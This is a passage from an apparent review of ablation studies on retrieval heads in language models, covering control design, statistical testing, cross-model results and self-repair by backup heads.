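Heads in some layers matter more to a model's general performance than heads in others. When Xu removed all 16 heads in the first layer of one of the small models, its average error on ordinary text (the loss) rose from 1.71 to 3.96, whereas removing the four heads that handled the secret code raised it only to 1.82. If the retrieval heads are in sensitive layers and the random heads are mostly elsewhere, removing the retrieval heads may do more damage just because of the layers they are in.

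A layer-matched control prevents this by removing as many heads from each layer as the top-head ablation does. In Huang's experiment, where four of the five top heads were in the first two layers, removing layer-matched heads had an average effect of 0.051, compared with 0.029 for heads drawn from any layer. Removing the top heads had an effect of 0.412, far above both, so the stricter control did not change the conclusion.

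Gema and colleagues sample their random heads uniformly from the whole network, but high LOCOS scores in Qwen3-8B are concentrated in late layers. The ten highest-scoring groups of heads that share keys and values all lie between layers 29 and 34 of 36. The random heads therefore tend to differ from the retrieval heads in depth as well as in function. In *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, a study of models that take in sound and video, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) choose control heads that are not retrieval heads but match them by layer. They zero heads before the output projection and test on examples that they did not use to find the retrieval heads.

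Matching by layer can also make the control heads very similar to the target heads. In OLMoE, a model with seven billion parameters, Xu removed four induction heads, and accuracy fell from 4.8% to zero. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy to 1.3%. Xu suggests that those layers contain many heads with related functions. If so, the control understates how much the four heads differ from ordinary ones, though it also shows that other heads in those layers matter.

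A layer may have too few non-target heads to supply a control of equal size. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ablated "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences in a model's reasoning. When they removed 512 heads, about 27% of the model, the targets included most heads in some late layers. For these layers they used the lowest-scoring heads as the control. If 60% of a layer's heads are targets, the lowest-scoring 60% consists of the 40% that are not targets and another 20% that are, so a third of the control heads are also targets. Retrieval heads make up a much smaller share of a model, but the same problem could arise if many of them were in one layer.

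### Matching attention

Retrieval heads attend to the text more than most other heads do. Xu classified heads by where they attend most disproportionately, and in three models with about a billion active parameters, 54% to 78% of heads were in the first-token class. A random draw of heads from such a model therefore consists largely of first-token heads. Removing them may barely lower the score on a needle test because they carry little information from the text, so almost any set of heads that attends to the text could look important by comparison.

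One solution is to choose random heads that send as much attention to the text as the heads under test. Kadir and Sonntag did the equivalent for images. They matched random heads by both layer and amount of attention to the image, and every effect they had found with layer matching alone remained. This suggests that the heads they tested matter because of what they attend to within the image, not just because they attend to it. The controls of Huang, Xu, and Wang and colleagues match layers but not attention, so part of the gap they report may reflect a difference between heads that attend to the text or video and heads that mostly do not.

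### Choosing the heads and the test

An experimenter who ranks heads by the damage their removal causes must measure that effect again on new data. Even if none of a thousand heads had any effect, random measurement error would make the top thirty look important. Huang used 100 prompts to choose the top five heads and another 100 to test them. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves (a rank correlation of 0.974), so chance had little influence on the choice. Gema and colleagues likewise ablate their heads on 800 tests that they did not use for scoring. Such a split guards against random error, but because both halves use the same type of question, it cannot show that heads chosen using questions about a secret number would also matter for questions about a contract.

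The task must also leave room for the score to change. GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy. It got 99.5% right on the copying task, but an ablation there can do real damage without changing the answer. Removing one of the top five heads lowered the right word's typical probability from about 0.44 to an average of about 0.29, at which it could easily still be the most likely word. Huang therefore measured log-probability, which shows this drop.

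*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* met the same problem in OLMo-2, which found the needle every time. The experiment zeroed 16 of the 128 numbers in each of 30 retrieval heads, one head at a time, and accuracy stayed at 100% throughout. The paper rightly treats this result as uninformative, not as evidence that the heads are unimportant.

The same caution applies to controls, where it is easier to overlook. A control score of 100% does not show that the random heads contributed nothing, because removing them may have made the model less confident without changing any answers.

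Some of Xu's accuracy scores are instead close to zero. OLMo 1B answered 20 of 2,000 prompts correctly (1%) before ablation, one after the targeted ablation, and 44 after the random ablation. The direction is clear, but the result is based on a few dozen correct answers.

### How many random draws?

A random draw is only one of many possible sets, and some sets may do much more damage than others. To find out where the tested set falls in this range, an experimenter draws R random sets and counts how many of them, b, have at least as large an effect. The p-value is then

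p = (b + 1)/(R + 1)

If the tested set were no different from a random one, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all R + 1 sets. Its chance of ranking first would be 1/(R + 1), so this is the lowest possible p-value.

Testing several sets of heads requires stronger evidence because one of them may come first by luck. Holm's correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests. The last column of the table applies this correction for twelve tests, the number Kadir and Sonntag ran.

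| Random draws | Smallest possible p | Smallest p after correction for 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.57 |
| 250 | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

With three random draws, the p-value is 0.25 even if removing the chosen heads eliminates retrieval and removing any of the random sets is harmless. Such a result is still useful, since a fall to zero against three controls near the baseline is hard to attribute to luck, but this assumes that other random sets would behave like those three. Wang and colleagues use three draws and assess significance by resampling their test examples, which estimates how the result would vary with other examples but is much less informative about how it would vary with other random heads.

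Xu's results for Pythia 1B show how unrepresentative one random draw can be. The intact model got 4% of answers right on a test of repeated patterns. Removing one random set of heads, matched by layer, raised this to 36%. Eight more sets drawn the same way gave an average of 8%, with a range from under 1% to 28%. Xu tried several explanations but could not find why the first set raised accuracy so much. In OLMo 1B, all eight additional draws were within about one percentage point of the baseline, so a single draw would have been enough, but an experimenter cannot know this in advance.

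A control score above the intact model's also distorts any measure that compares random and targeted ablations directly. Wang and colleagues define the effect of a set of heads as the average score after random ablations minus the score after the targeted one. For Pythia 1B, Xu's first random draw alone would give an effect of 36 percentage points, although the intact model's score could fall by at most 4. Reports should therefore include the intact model's score alongside the other two.

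Kadir and Sonntag built twelve sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, using different questions, images and places from which to measure attention. They tested how much the model's answer got worse when the heads in each set could not attend to the image, and whether forcing those heads to attend to a particular part of the image changed the answer.

In the first test, none of the four sets chosen by attention from the last token of the prompt did more damage than its random controls. Several other sets did more damage than all 20 of their controls, but this was not significant after correction for twelve tests. Kadir and Sonntag then drew 250 random sets for each of the two strongest, and both did more damage than all 250, by at least 17 standard deviations. Their corrected p-value was 0.048, the lowest possible with 250 draws.

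In the second test, no chosen set did significantly better than its layer-matched controls. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, a wider range than the twelve chosen sets. Compared with a single random set, a chosen set could therefore have looked very effective or worse than random, depending on the draw. Kadir and Sonntag point out that earlier work on such heads, by Gandikota and Bau and by Park and colleagues, relied on a single random draw.

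Testing many random sets takes a lot of compute if the model has to run again for each one. Huang avoided this by measuring each of the 144 heads once and then averaging those measurements in 1,000 random groups of five. None of the random groups matched the top five, which gives p = 0.001. But this procedure compares the average effects of single heads without removing five together, so it would miss a group whose members can compensate for one another. To show that a set of retrieval heads is jointly necessary, the experimenter has to remove each random set as a group.

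### Heads in one layer are not independent

Statistical tests that treat each head as independent evidence can also mislead. For example, a model might have two layers of four heads each, with some property equal to 10 for every head in the first layer and 5 for every head in the second. If three retrieval heads are in the first layer and one is in the second, the property averages 8.75 for retrieval heads and 6.25 for the rest. This difference comes entirely from the layers, since the property doesn't vary between heads in the same layer.

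A layer-clustered permutation test detects this. It shuffles the labels "retrieval head" and "other head" within each layer, recalculates the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. In the example, every shuffle gives the observed difference of 2.5, so the p-value is 1. Each shuffle picks a random set with the same number of heads per layer as the real set of retrieval heads, so the test applies the same reasoning as a layer-matched control to a property of the heads.

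*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* used this test, with 10,000 shuffles, to compare heads by the size of their query weights rather than by the effect of ablation. In LLaMA-2, these weights were about half a standard deviation larger in retrieval heads than in other heads. An ordinary t-test, which treats all 1,024 heads as independent, gave a p-value of 0.000007, but the layer-clustered test gave 0.43. The differences in Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 remained significant, although they went in opposite directions.

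### The bottom-ranked control

Random heads are a weak comparison when the detector selects heads for their effect on the answer. LOCOS, the detector of Gema and colleagues, ranks heads by how much they raise the logit of the correct answer from the needle. Removing its top heads is bound to lower that logit, whether or not they perform retrieval. Random heads mostly contribute little to the logit, so removing them would look harmless either way. Gema and colleagues recognise that the ablation result might therefore be circular.

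Gema and colleagues tested whether removing any heads that contribute strongly to the correct answer's logit would lower the models' scores. They removed the heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which they interpret as strongly raising that logit by drawing on the rest of the text instead of the needle. After they removed up to 50 of these heads in each of six models, the models' scores stayed close to those after random ablation.

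This answers the objection only if the bottom-ranked heads do raise the answer's logit. A negative LOCOS score can also mean that what a head takes from the needle lowers that logit, which seems more likely for strongly negative scores. With a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text, the LOCOS formula divides the contribution of the other 2,988 tokens by 249. To score −1, a head that takes nothing from the needle would have to add 249 to the answer's logit from the rest of the text, whereas a head that subtracts 1 at the needle gets the same score.

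If many of the bottom-ranked heads make the correct answer less likely, removing them would be harmless even if the circularity objection were correct. A stronger control would use heads from the same layers as the top heads, with similar total contributions to the correct answer, but whose contributions come mostly from outside the needle.

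## Does removing the top-ranked heads break retrieval?

Removing the top-ranked heads breaks retrieval in every model discussed here, though only partly in some. For the experiments in the table, researchers used a detector to choose 2% to 10% of a model's heads, removed them, and compared the result with removing the same number of heads chosen at random. All scores are out of 100.

| Study | Model | Heads removed | Task | Score without top heads | Score without random heads |
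|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-80K | 20 | Recite a needle | 63.6 | 94.7 |
| Wu and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 100 | Answer questions about news articles | 32.3 | 55.4 |
| *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* | OLMo-2-7B | 87 | Repeat a passphrase | 0 | 100 |
| *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* | Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | Repeat a passphrase | 58 | 100 |
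| Gema and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 50 | Infer an answer from a needle | 0 | 36 to 40 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Top 5% | Repeat a number spoken in a video | 0 | 96.9 |

The tasks and metrics differ between rows, so only the last two columns within a row are comparable. In the five rows where the papers report the intact model's score, removing random heads changed that score by less than five points.

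### Reciting a needle

Wu and colleagues removed heads from three models (Llama-2-7B-80K, Yi-6B-200K and Mixtral-8x7B) in order of retrieval score, highest first, and tested the models on needles they had not used to find the heads. With 50 heads removed, the needle score was below 50 in all three models. Removing random heads did much less damage. They found the same contrast in Jamba, a hybrid model in which only some layers use attention.

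They matched the random heads by number but don't mention matching them by layer. The nine retrieval heads that they label in Llama-2-7B-80K lie between layers 6 and 19 of 32, whereas random heads can come from any layer. Some of the 31-point gap in the first row could therefore arise because those middle layers are important. This probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because Wang and colleagues drew their random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads and found a gap of 97 points, although in a different kind of model.

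*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, a single-author preprint by Cengizhan Bayram, reports the largest drop in text retrieval. The needle is a passphrase of five random characters, placed in texts of about 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, with 50 tests at each length. OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 both repeated every passphrase when intact. After Bayram zeroed all the heads that the detector had found, 87 in OLMo-2 and 58 in Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 repeated none of the passphrases and Qwen2.5 still repeated 58%. Zeroing the same number of random heads from outside the detected set did not lower either model's score.

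Bayram points out that the scoring makes the result nearly all-or-nothing, because a passphrase counts as correct only if all five characters are right. A model that gets each character right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole passphrase right only 59% of the time, so Qwen2.5's 58% could mean that the model still retrieves most of what it needs. Even OLMo-2's zero is compatible with partial retrieval. A model that got each character right 40% of the time would repeat about one passphrase in a hundred, and would have about a one-in-five chance of repeating none in 150 tests.

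Bayram does not describe any layer matching for this experiment, although another experiment in the same paper has it. The models ran with weights compressed to 8 bits, and the needle test was the only task. Bayram acknowledges that no second researcher has reproduced the results. A fall from 100% to zero is still unlikely to be an accident, but these limitations make the exact size of the effect in either model less certain than the figures suggest.

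That separate experiment complicates the result for Qwen2.5. It disables part of each of the top 30 heads at once, rather than deleting them. Each head uses 128 dimensions to match queries with keys, and the experiment zeroes the 16 that are most useful over long distances. OLMo-2 still repeated 88.5% of the passphrases, as one might expect from partial damage. Qwen2.5 repeated only 31%, fewer than when it had lost 58 heads completely.

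The two tests of Qwen2.5 differed, since the second used only 4,096-token texts with the needle in the middle. Still, partial damage could plausibly be worse than zeroing a head, which removes its output entirely. A head that can no longer find the right place still produces output, which may pass wrong information to later layers.

### Documents, word problems and remembered facts

Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on tasks closer to ordinary use. GPT-4 wrote questions about paragraphs from recent news articles, so that the model could not have learned the answers in training, and the replies were scored by F1, a measure of word overlap. The intact model scored 55.7. Removing its top 50 retrieval heads lowered the score to 47.5, and removing the top 100 lowered it to 32.3, whereas removing the same numbers of random heads left it at 56.7 and 55.4. (The paper's stated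 reductions of 9.2 and 23.1 are the gaps between the retrieval-head and random-head scores.) The retrieval heads clearly matter for such questions, but the model kept more than half of its original score with a tenth of its heads removed, perhaps partly because F1 gives credit for incomplete answers.

They then ran three benchmarks with and without chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes intermediate steps before answering. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, and MuSiQue contains questions that require combining several facts. The scores below come from the labels on the paper's bar charts, and the result for 50 heads is listed before the result for 100.

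| Benchmark | Intact | Top heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 45.1 | 22.1, 2.0 | 34.4, 21.3 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 2.5 | 1.8, 2.3 | 2.8, 2.3 |
| MMLU, with reasoning | 43.6 | 26.1, 24.8 | 37.6, 29.3 |
| MMLU, answer only | 57.0 | 57.2, 54.0 | 55.6, 54.2 |
| MuSiQue, with reasoning | 11.4 | 9.3, 9.9 | 14.2, 11.3 |
| MuSiQue, answer only | 17.2 | 16.0, 14.6 | 14.9, 12.5 |

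Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends on retrieval heads because each step must refer back to the question, while direct answers come mostly from knowledge stored in the weights. The figures only partly support this conclusion.

The MMLU results are the best evidence that removing retrieval heads does more damage when the model reasons before answering. Without reasoning, removing 100 retrieval heads lowered the model's score by three points, about the same as removing 100 random heads. With reasoning, removing 50 retrieval heads lowered it by 17.5 points, compared with 6 for random heads. The comparison at 100 heads is less informative because the model scored 24.8, and guessing among four options would give 25.

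On GSM8K with reasoning, removing 100 random heads also more than halved the score, to about the level reached by removing 50 retrieval heads. The drop was 24 points, compared with 43 when the top 100 retrieval heads were removed. The answer-only result for GSM8K is uninformative because the intact model's score was only 2.5% and could hardly fall.

Mistral's small losses on MuSiQue are also hard to interpret because the intact model scored so low. In the answer-only version, removing random heads hurt slightly more than removing retrieval heads. Gema and colleagues used the same benchmark with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy was 0.55 before ablation. Removing the top 50 heads ranked by LOCOS, which measures how much a head's output contributes to the answer, lowered it to 0.08. Mistral therefore probably showed a small effect because it started with a low score, not because the task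 requires little retrieval.

One failure that Wu and colleagues print also makes it unclear what the ablation damaged. The problem asks for the total cost of three pairs each of shorts at $16.50, pants at $22.50 and shoes at $42. Without its top 100 heads, the model left out the shoes and changed the price of the pants to $22, which both look like failures to read the question. But it also calculated three times $16.50 as $59.10 instead of $49.50, which is an arithmetic error.

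### Answers that the model has to infer

Heads chosen because they copy text might matter less when the question and answer are worded differently. Gema and colleagues tested this on NoLiMa, using texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and questions like the one about Yuki and the Eiffel Tower. They scored answers from 0 to 1 using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer appears in the output in the right order.

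The intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on NoLiMa. Removing its top five LOCOS heads lowered this to 0.321, and removing the top 50 lowered it to 0.000. Removing the 50 heads with the highest copying scores on ordinary needle tests lowered it only to 0.292. Calculating the copying scores on NoLiMa itself gave an even less useful ranking. Removing the top 50 heads in that ranking left the score at 0.337, and removing the top five raised it slightly, to 0.428. Removing random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. The results were similar in most of the other models. Removing 50 LOCOS heads brought five of the six models close to zero, and the sixth, Qwen3-32B, to 0.077.

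LOCOS might do better than the copying score because it doesn't require an exact match, or because it measures what a head writes. To separate these explanations, Gema and colleagues built an attention-only version, which compares a head's attention to the needle with its attention to the rest of the text and ignores the head's output. In Qwen3-8B, removing the top 50 heads by this score left retrieval performance at 0.148, compared with 0.292 for the copying score and 0.000 for LOCOS. Roughly half of LOCOS's advantage in that model therefore seems to come from dropping the exact-match requirement, and half from measuring what heads write.

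The method that finds more damaging heads varies by model. LOCOS also did better than the attention-only score in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B, while the two did about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only score did better. Removing its top 20 heads reduced retrieval performance to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the top 20 LOCOS heads, and its heads were still more damaging when the top 50 were removed.

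Gema and colleagues tested whether LOCOS went wrong in Gemma-3-27B because it ignores later layers. They added a tuned lens, a learned correction for each layer that estimates how later layers will transform its output. This closed much of the gap when they removed many heads, but when they removed only a few, removing the heads ranked highest by the original LOCOS did the most damage. Ignoring later layers therefore explains only part of the exception. In this model, where a head reads predicted its importance better than the available estimates of what it writes.

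Gema and colleagues also removed the LOCOS heads before running an ordinary needle test, which measures copying. Scores fell in five of the six models, though less steeply than on NoLiMa. Models therefore seem to use some heads for both kinds of question and others mainly when the answer requires inference.

The ranking of the detectors is less clear on tasks that Gema and colleagues didn't use to choose the heads. Besides MuSiQue, they used BABILong, where the model must follow objects and people through a long story. For example, Daniel picks up a football, drops it, picks it up again and walks to the kitchen, and the model must say where the football is. The text mentions many places, so copying a place that appears near the word "football" isn't enough. Removing 50 LOCOS heads lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on BABILong from 0.62 to 0.20.

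Across six models and two benchmarks, removing LOCOS heads lowered accuracy the most in six of the twelve comparisons, and by at least 0.10 in eight. Removing random heads changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 in eleven. On MuSiQue, removing copying-score heads lowered accuracy more than removing LOCOS heads in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. On BABILong, removing copying-score heads slightly raised accuracy in three models, while removing LOCOS heads lowered it in all six. Neither detector finds the heads that matter most for every task, even within the same model.

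### Is the damage specific to retrieval?

To check for general damage, Gema and colleagues gave the ablated models three sets of questions that need no document, about cities and their countries, simple sums and well-known facts. They compared the losses using a dissociation score,

DS = (R₀ − R)/R₀ − (P₀ − P)/P₀

where R is the NoLiMa score, P is average accuracy on the three control tasks, and the subscript 0 marks the intact model. If R falls from 0.40 to 0.04 while P falls from 0.80 to 0.76, for instance, the dissociation score is 0.90 − 0.05, or 0.85. A score of 1 would mean that retrieval had disappeared without any loss on the control tasks.

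In all six models, LOCOS heads reached a higher peak on this measure than heads chosen by the copying score or at random, and accuracy on the control tasks stayed close to normal. This is good evidence that the models don't need these heads for every task. However, each method's peak is taken at the number of heads that gives it the highest score, so the peaks somewhat overstate how well every detector performs.

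The control questions are also only a line or two long, while a NoLiMa prompt runs to thousands of tokens. A model that had lost the general ability to handle long prompts would show the same pattern as one that had lost only the ability to find facts in them. A more informative control would put the question of which country Paris belongs to at the end of a 5,000-token NoLiMa text. If the model still answered correctly, prompt length could not explain its failure to find the needle.

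There is less evidence on fluency. Wu and colleagues use examples to support their claim that retrieval heads affect facts and not language. In one, a model with 20 of these heads removed gave a fluent but wrong answer, recommending going to the beach instead of eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. But with 100 removed, the model answered a question about a fictional desert described in the prompt with a sentence about gnomes that ended "in origin is a key to D Vixen". With 100 random heads removed instead, it gave a short, accurate list of the desert's features. Removing 100 retrieval heads therefore seems to have damaged the model's language as well as its recall, at least on this prompt.

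Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, is a more systematic test. In Bayram's milder experiment, zeroing 16 dimensions per head raised perplexity by 0.9% in OLMo-2 and by about 10% in Qwen2.5, so even partial damage to Qwen2.5's retrieval heads affected more than the needle test. Bayram does not report perplexity for the complete removal of the 87 or 58 heads.

An experiment with AI agents has a better built-in check for general damage. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (Hong, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied models doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game. Adding a record of an earlier, similar task to the prompt raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score from about 46 to 71. Masking the ten heads that attended most to the useful parts of such records removed most of this gain, while masking random heads had only a minor effect.

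If masking heads only removes the model's access to the record, its score should fall to about what it gets without a record. A much larger fall would point to general damage. When Hong and colleagues masked just five heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the model lost most of its gain from having the record. But it scored only about 1 on ALFWorld without a record, so general damage could not have pushed its score much lower. They found the same pattern on ScienceWorld, a game of simple science experiments, where both models scored about 30 or more without a record, so a larger fall would have been visible.

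### Images and sound

Researchers have run similar ablations on models that take in images, video and sound. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) reports on four vision-language models that had to find the part of an image described by a phrase. Masking the top 20 heads lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while masking 20 random heads had little effect. With the top heads masked, the models still answered in the right format but gave the wrong location. Wang and colleagues put a six-digit number into a long video, either in speech or in a banner shown for one second. Removing the top 5% of heads eliminated retrieval of the spoken number in all four models they tested, and eliminated most retrieval of the displayed one. They also removed only the 14 heads in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B that ranked in the top 20 for both speech and banners. The model's score on MathVista, a test of visual maths,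 fell 22 points further than when layer-matched random heads were removed. For 14 heads chosen for retrieving natural images, the equivalent difference was 2.5 points. The 14 speech-and-banner heads may do more than retrieval, or visual maths may depend heavily on reading values from figures, and the ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### What it means for a group to be necessary

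With its 87 retrieval heads removed, OLMo-2 did not recover a complete passphrase in any of 150 attempts. This rules out a complete spare mechanism among the other 937 heads that can take over immediately.

However, other heads may be just as necessary as the ones removed, for instance if some heads locate the passage and others turn it into an answer. Gema and colleagues' results are compatible with this. In Gemma-3-12B, removing LOCOS heads did the most damage on NoLiMa, while removing copying-score heads did the most on MuSiQue. But the two lists may also overlap, or the two tasks may rely on different heads.

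A partial failure is harder to interpret because different causes can produce the same score. Qwen2.5 still repeated 58% of the passphrases with all 58 heads removed. The detector may have missed some of the heads that normally retrieve the passphrase, or heads that normally contribute little may have contributed more after the removal.

Nor does the score of zero for Qwen3-8B show how many of the 50 removed heads the model actually needed.

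## How many heads must go before retrieval fails, and do the others take over?

How many heads a model can lose depends partly on how far the right answer's logit is above its strongest rival's. Suppose four retrieval heads each add 2 to the right answer's logit, for a total of 8, and the strongest rival has a logit of 5. Losing one head lowers the total to 6, so the model still answers correctly, but losing a second lowers it to 4 and the model gets the answer wrong.

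| Heads removed | Logit of the right answer | Lead over a rival at 5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | correct |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | correct |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | wrong |
| 3 | 2 | −3 | wrong |
| 4 | 0 | −5 | wrong |

The two heads contributed equally to the right answer's logit, but accuracy drops only when the second is removed. An experimenter who records only accuracy would therefore conclude that the first head did nothing and the second did everything. If only the right answer and its rival were in contention, the probability of the right answer would fall from 95% to 73% when the first head is removed, and to 27% when the second is removed as well. This model can lose one head and still answer correctly, but the other heads don't compensate for the loss. After both removals, the remaining three still add 2 each.

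Accuracy is usually averaged over many prompts, and the correct answer's lead over its rival varies from prompt to prompt. If the rival answers in four prompts scored 1, 3, 5 and 7, removing the heads one by one would lower accuracy to 75%, 50%, 25% and then zero. If every rival scored 5, accuracy would stay at 100% after the first removal and drop to zero after the second. The heads are identical in both cases, so a sudden collapse is not enough to show that the model depends on one crucial head, or a gradual decline to show that the heads do different jobs.

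*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* also cites a large lead as the reason damaging one retrieval head at a time never changed accuracy in OLMo-2.

### Removing part of the set

When Wu and colleagues removed retrieval heads, starting with the highest-scoring, the models first gave incomplete answers, typically once the heads scoring above 0.4 were gone. With more heads removed, the models increasingly invented answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that each head holds a small piece of the needle, and that the weaker heads together don't hold all of it.

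Wu and colleagues also describe the heads as compensating for one another, because a model that has lost some of them still retrieves part of the needle, but this is weak evidence of compensation. Suppose one head copies "eat a sandwich" and another copies "in Dolores Park". Without the second head, the model's answer includes the sandwich but omits the park, as Wu and colleagues observed, even though the first head copies only what it did before. Compensation would mean that the first head started copying "in Dolores Park" as well, which the experiment did not measure.

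Bayram produced more detailed curves by disabling only part of each chosen head. The models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that grows with position. Some pairs complete a full turn within a few tokens, while others take thousands, so the slow pairs are more useful for telling distant positions apart. Bayram zeroed the slowest eighth of each head's dimensions in a growing share of the heads the detector had found.

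| Model | Heads partly disabled | Share of detected heads | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30 | 30% | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51 | 50% | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 101 | 100% | 97.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 30 | 31% | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 60 | 62% | 22.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 100% | 69 |

In Qwen2.5-14B, removing the first 30 heads lowered the score by an average of 0.15 points per head, and removing the next 21 lowered it by 2.6 points per head. Removing the first 30 probably used up most of the model's lead on most prompts, so removing the next 21 led to wrong answers. It is less likely that the heads ranked 31 to 51 matter seventeen times as much as the 30 ranked above them. Bayram concludes that an experiment that always patches the top 30 heads may find no effect in a model with a hundred retrieval heads, even if the model depends on them.

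The results for Mistral also depend on which heads the detector selected. With half of Mistral's detected heads partly disabled, accuracy fell by 14 points. When Bayram did the same to control heads, which were matched by layer but not on the list, accuracy fell to zero. Bayram then selected heads with the stricter detector, which checks every token of the answer. Disabling half of that list lowered accuracy by 100 points, more than disabling all of the original list had, and the new control had no effect. Each result comes from a single run, but the contrast is large enough that any claim such as "60% of the heads must go" depends heavily on the detector.

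Nor do these percentages indicate how many whole heads a model can lose, since partial damage was worse than complete removal in Qwen2.5-7B.

Individual heads can also have spare capacity. In OLMo-2, Bayram zeroed different numbers of the 128 dimensions in each of the top 30 heads, about 36% of those detected in that run. Accuracy fell to 98.5% with the slowest 8 dimensions zeroed, 88.5% with the slowest 16, and 17.5% with the slowest 32. Zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 98%. Bayram concludes that the heads encode the position signal redundantly across a band of slow dimensions, none of which is critical alone. Accuracy again falls little at first and then steeply, as one would expect if the model initially favors the correct answer by a wide margin.

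### When a single head matters

Removing a single head can change accuracy substantially when the correct answer has only a small lead over the alternatives. *SEAL* (Lee, Seok and colleagues, 2025) removed one head at a time from LongChat-7B-v1.5-32K, a model built for inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. The model had to find a named line in a long list and report the number on it, which had up to five digits. Removing some heads lowered accuracy by about 20 points, and removing others raised it by about as much.

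The intact model got 98% of the numbers right in texts of 9,000 tokens, but only 54% at 23,000 and 32% at 31,000. The right and wrong answers therefore probably had similar scores on many of the longer prompts. In the four-head example, if a wrong answer scored 7, the right answer would lead by only 1, and losing any of the four heads would produce an error. If the wrong answer scored 9, the intact model would already be wrong, and removing a head that added 2 to that score would correct the model's answer.

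Lee and colleagues examined one such near miss, in which the model wrote 24856 instead of 24819. At the first digit that differs, some heads raised the logit for the wrong digit, 5, more than the logit for the right one, 1. The logit for 1 was still visibly raised, which the researchers take as a sign that the model retained some ability to retrieve the right number. Adjusting the strength of the model's heads later corrected the answer.

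The 20-point changes are the largest among about a thousand heads, so some may be partly due to chance. The paper's accuracy scores are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 prompts per length, so a 20-point change would be ten answers. But Lee and colleagues found that heads had effects in the same direction on mid-length and long texts, which would be unlikely if the changes were only noise.

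A head can affect retrieval without being a retrieval head. The head whose removal improved retrieval most is in the second layer, where a change can affect almost everything the model computes afterwards. Zeroing just one of its 128 output channels produced most of the improvement.

### Spare heads and backup heads

A model can survive the loss of a head because other heads were already contributing enough, or because another head begins to contribute more. Suppose the model in the first example has a fifth head that adds nothing while the other four are working, but adds 1.5 after two of them are removed. The right answer then has a logit of 5.5, which still exceeds the rival's 5. Someone who measured only accuracy could mistake this model for one whose extra head had worked alongside the others from the start. Telling the two apart requires comparing each head's contribution before and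 after the removal.

The best-known example of such a takeover comes from GPT-2 small, on a task that resembles retrieval over a very short distance. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the bag to", the model should continue with "Anna". According to *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), some heads detect that "Tom" appears twice, a second group stops later heads from attending to the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. The paper also identifies backup name movers, which normally do not copy the name but start doing so when the experimenters knock out the regular name movers.

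*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures this change in one of these backup heads. In the intact model, the head already placed 0.29 of its attention on the right name but raised that name relative to the wrong one by only 0.07. Removing the regular name movers tripled this contribution to 0.21, while the contribution of a randomly chosen head stayed near zero.

Attention predicted well which heads were backups. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked heads by where they attended in the intact model, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 96% of the time. If the same holds for retrieval, the heads most likely to take over are those that attend to the needle but contribute little to the answer. A detector based on attention alone would count them as retrieval heads, but one that measures what heads write would rank them low.

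A head may also be a "backup" in one task but not in general. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that the backup name movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text even when no other head is disabled. When they fed these heads the earlier-layer input that the regular name movers normally receive, the backups started copying names too. Both groups seem to respond to the same signal, and in the intact model the regular name movers usually act on it first.

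### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found a similar response in a larger model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They asked it to complete 1,209 factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one entire attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the model's original answer. In one example, when they replaced the output of attention layer 18, the contribution of layer 20 grew.

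Recovery was strongest when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit on average. But much of this recovery came from feed-forward layers rather than other attention heads. Some late feed-forward layers normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation. Their share of the recovery grew with the depth of the ablated layer, reaching almost all of it at layer 23 of 32.

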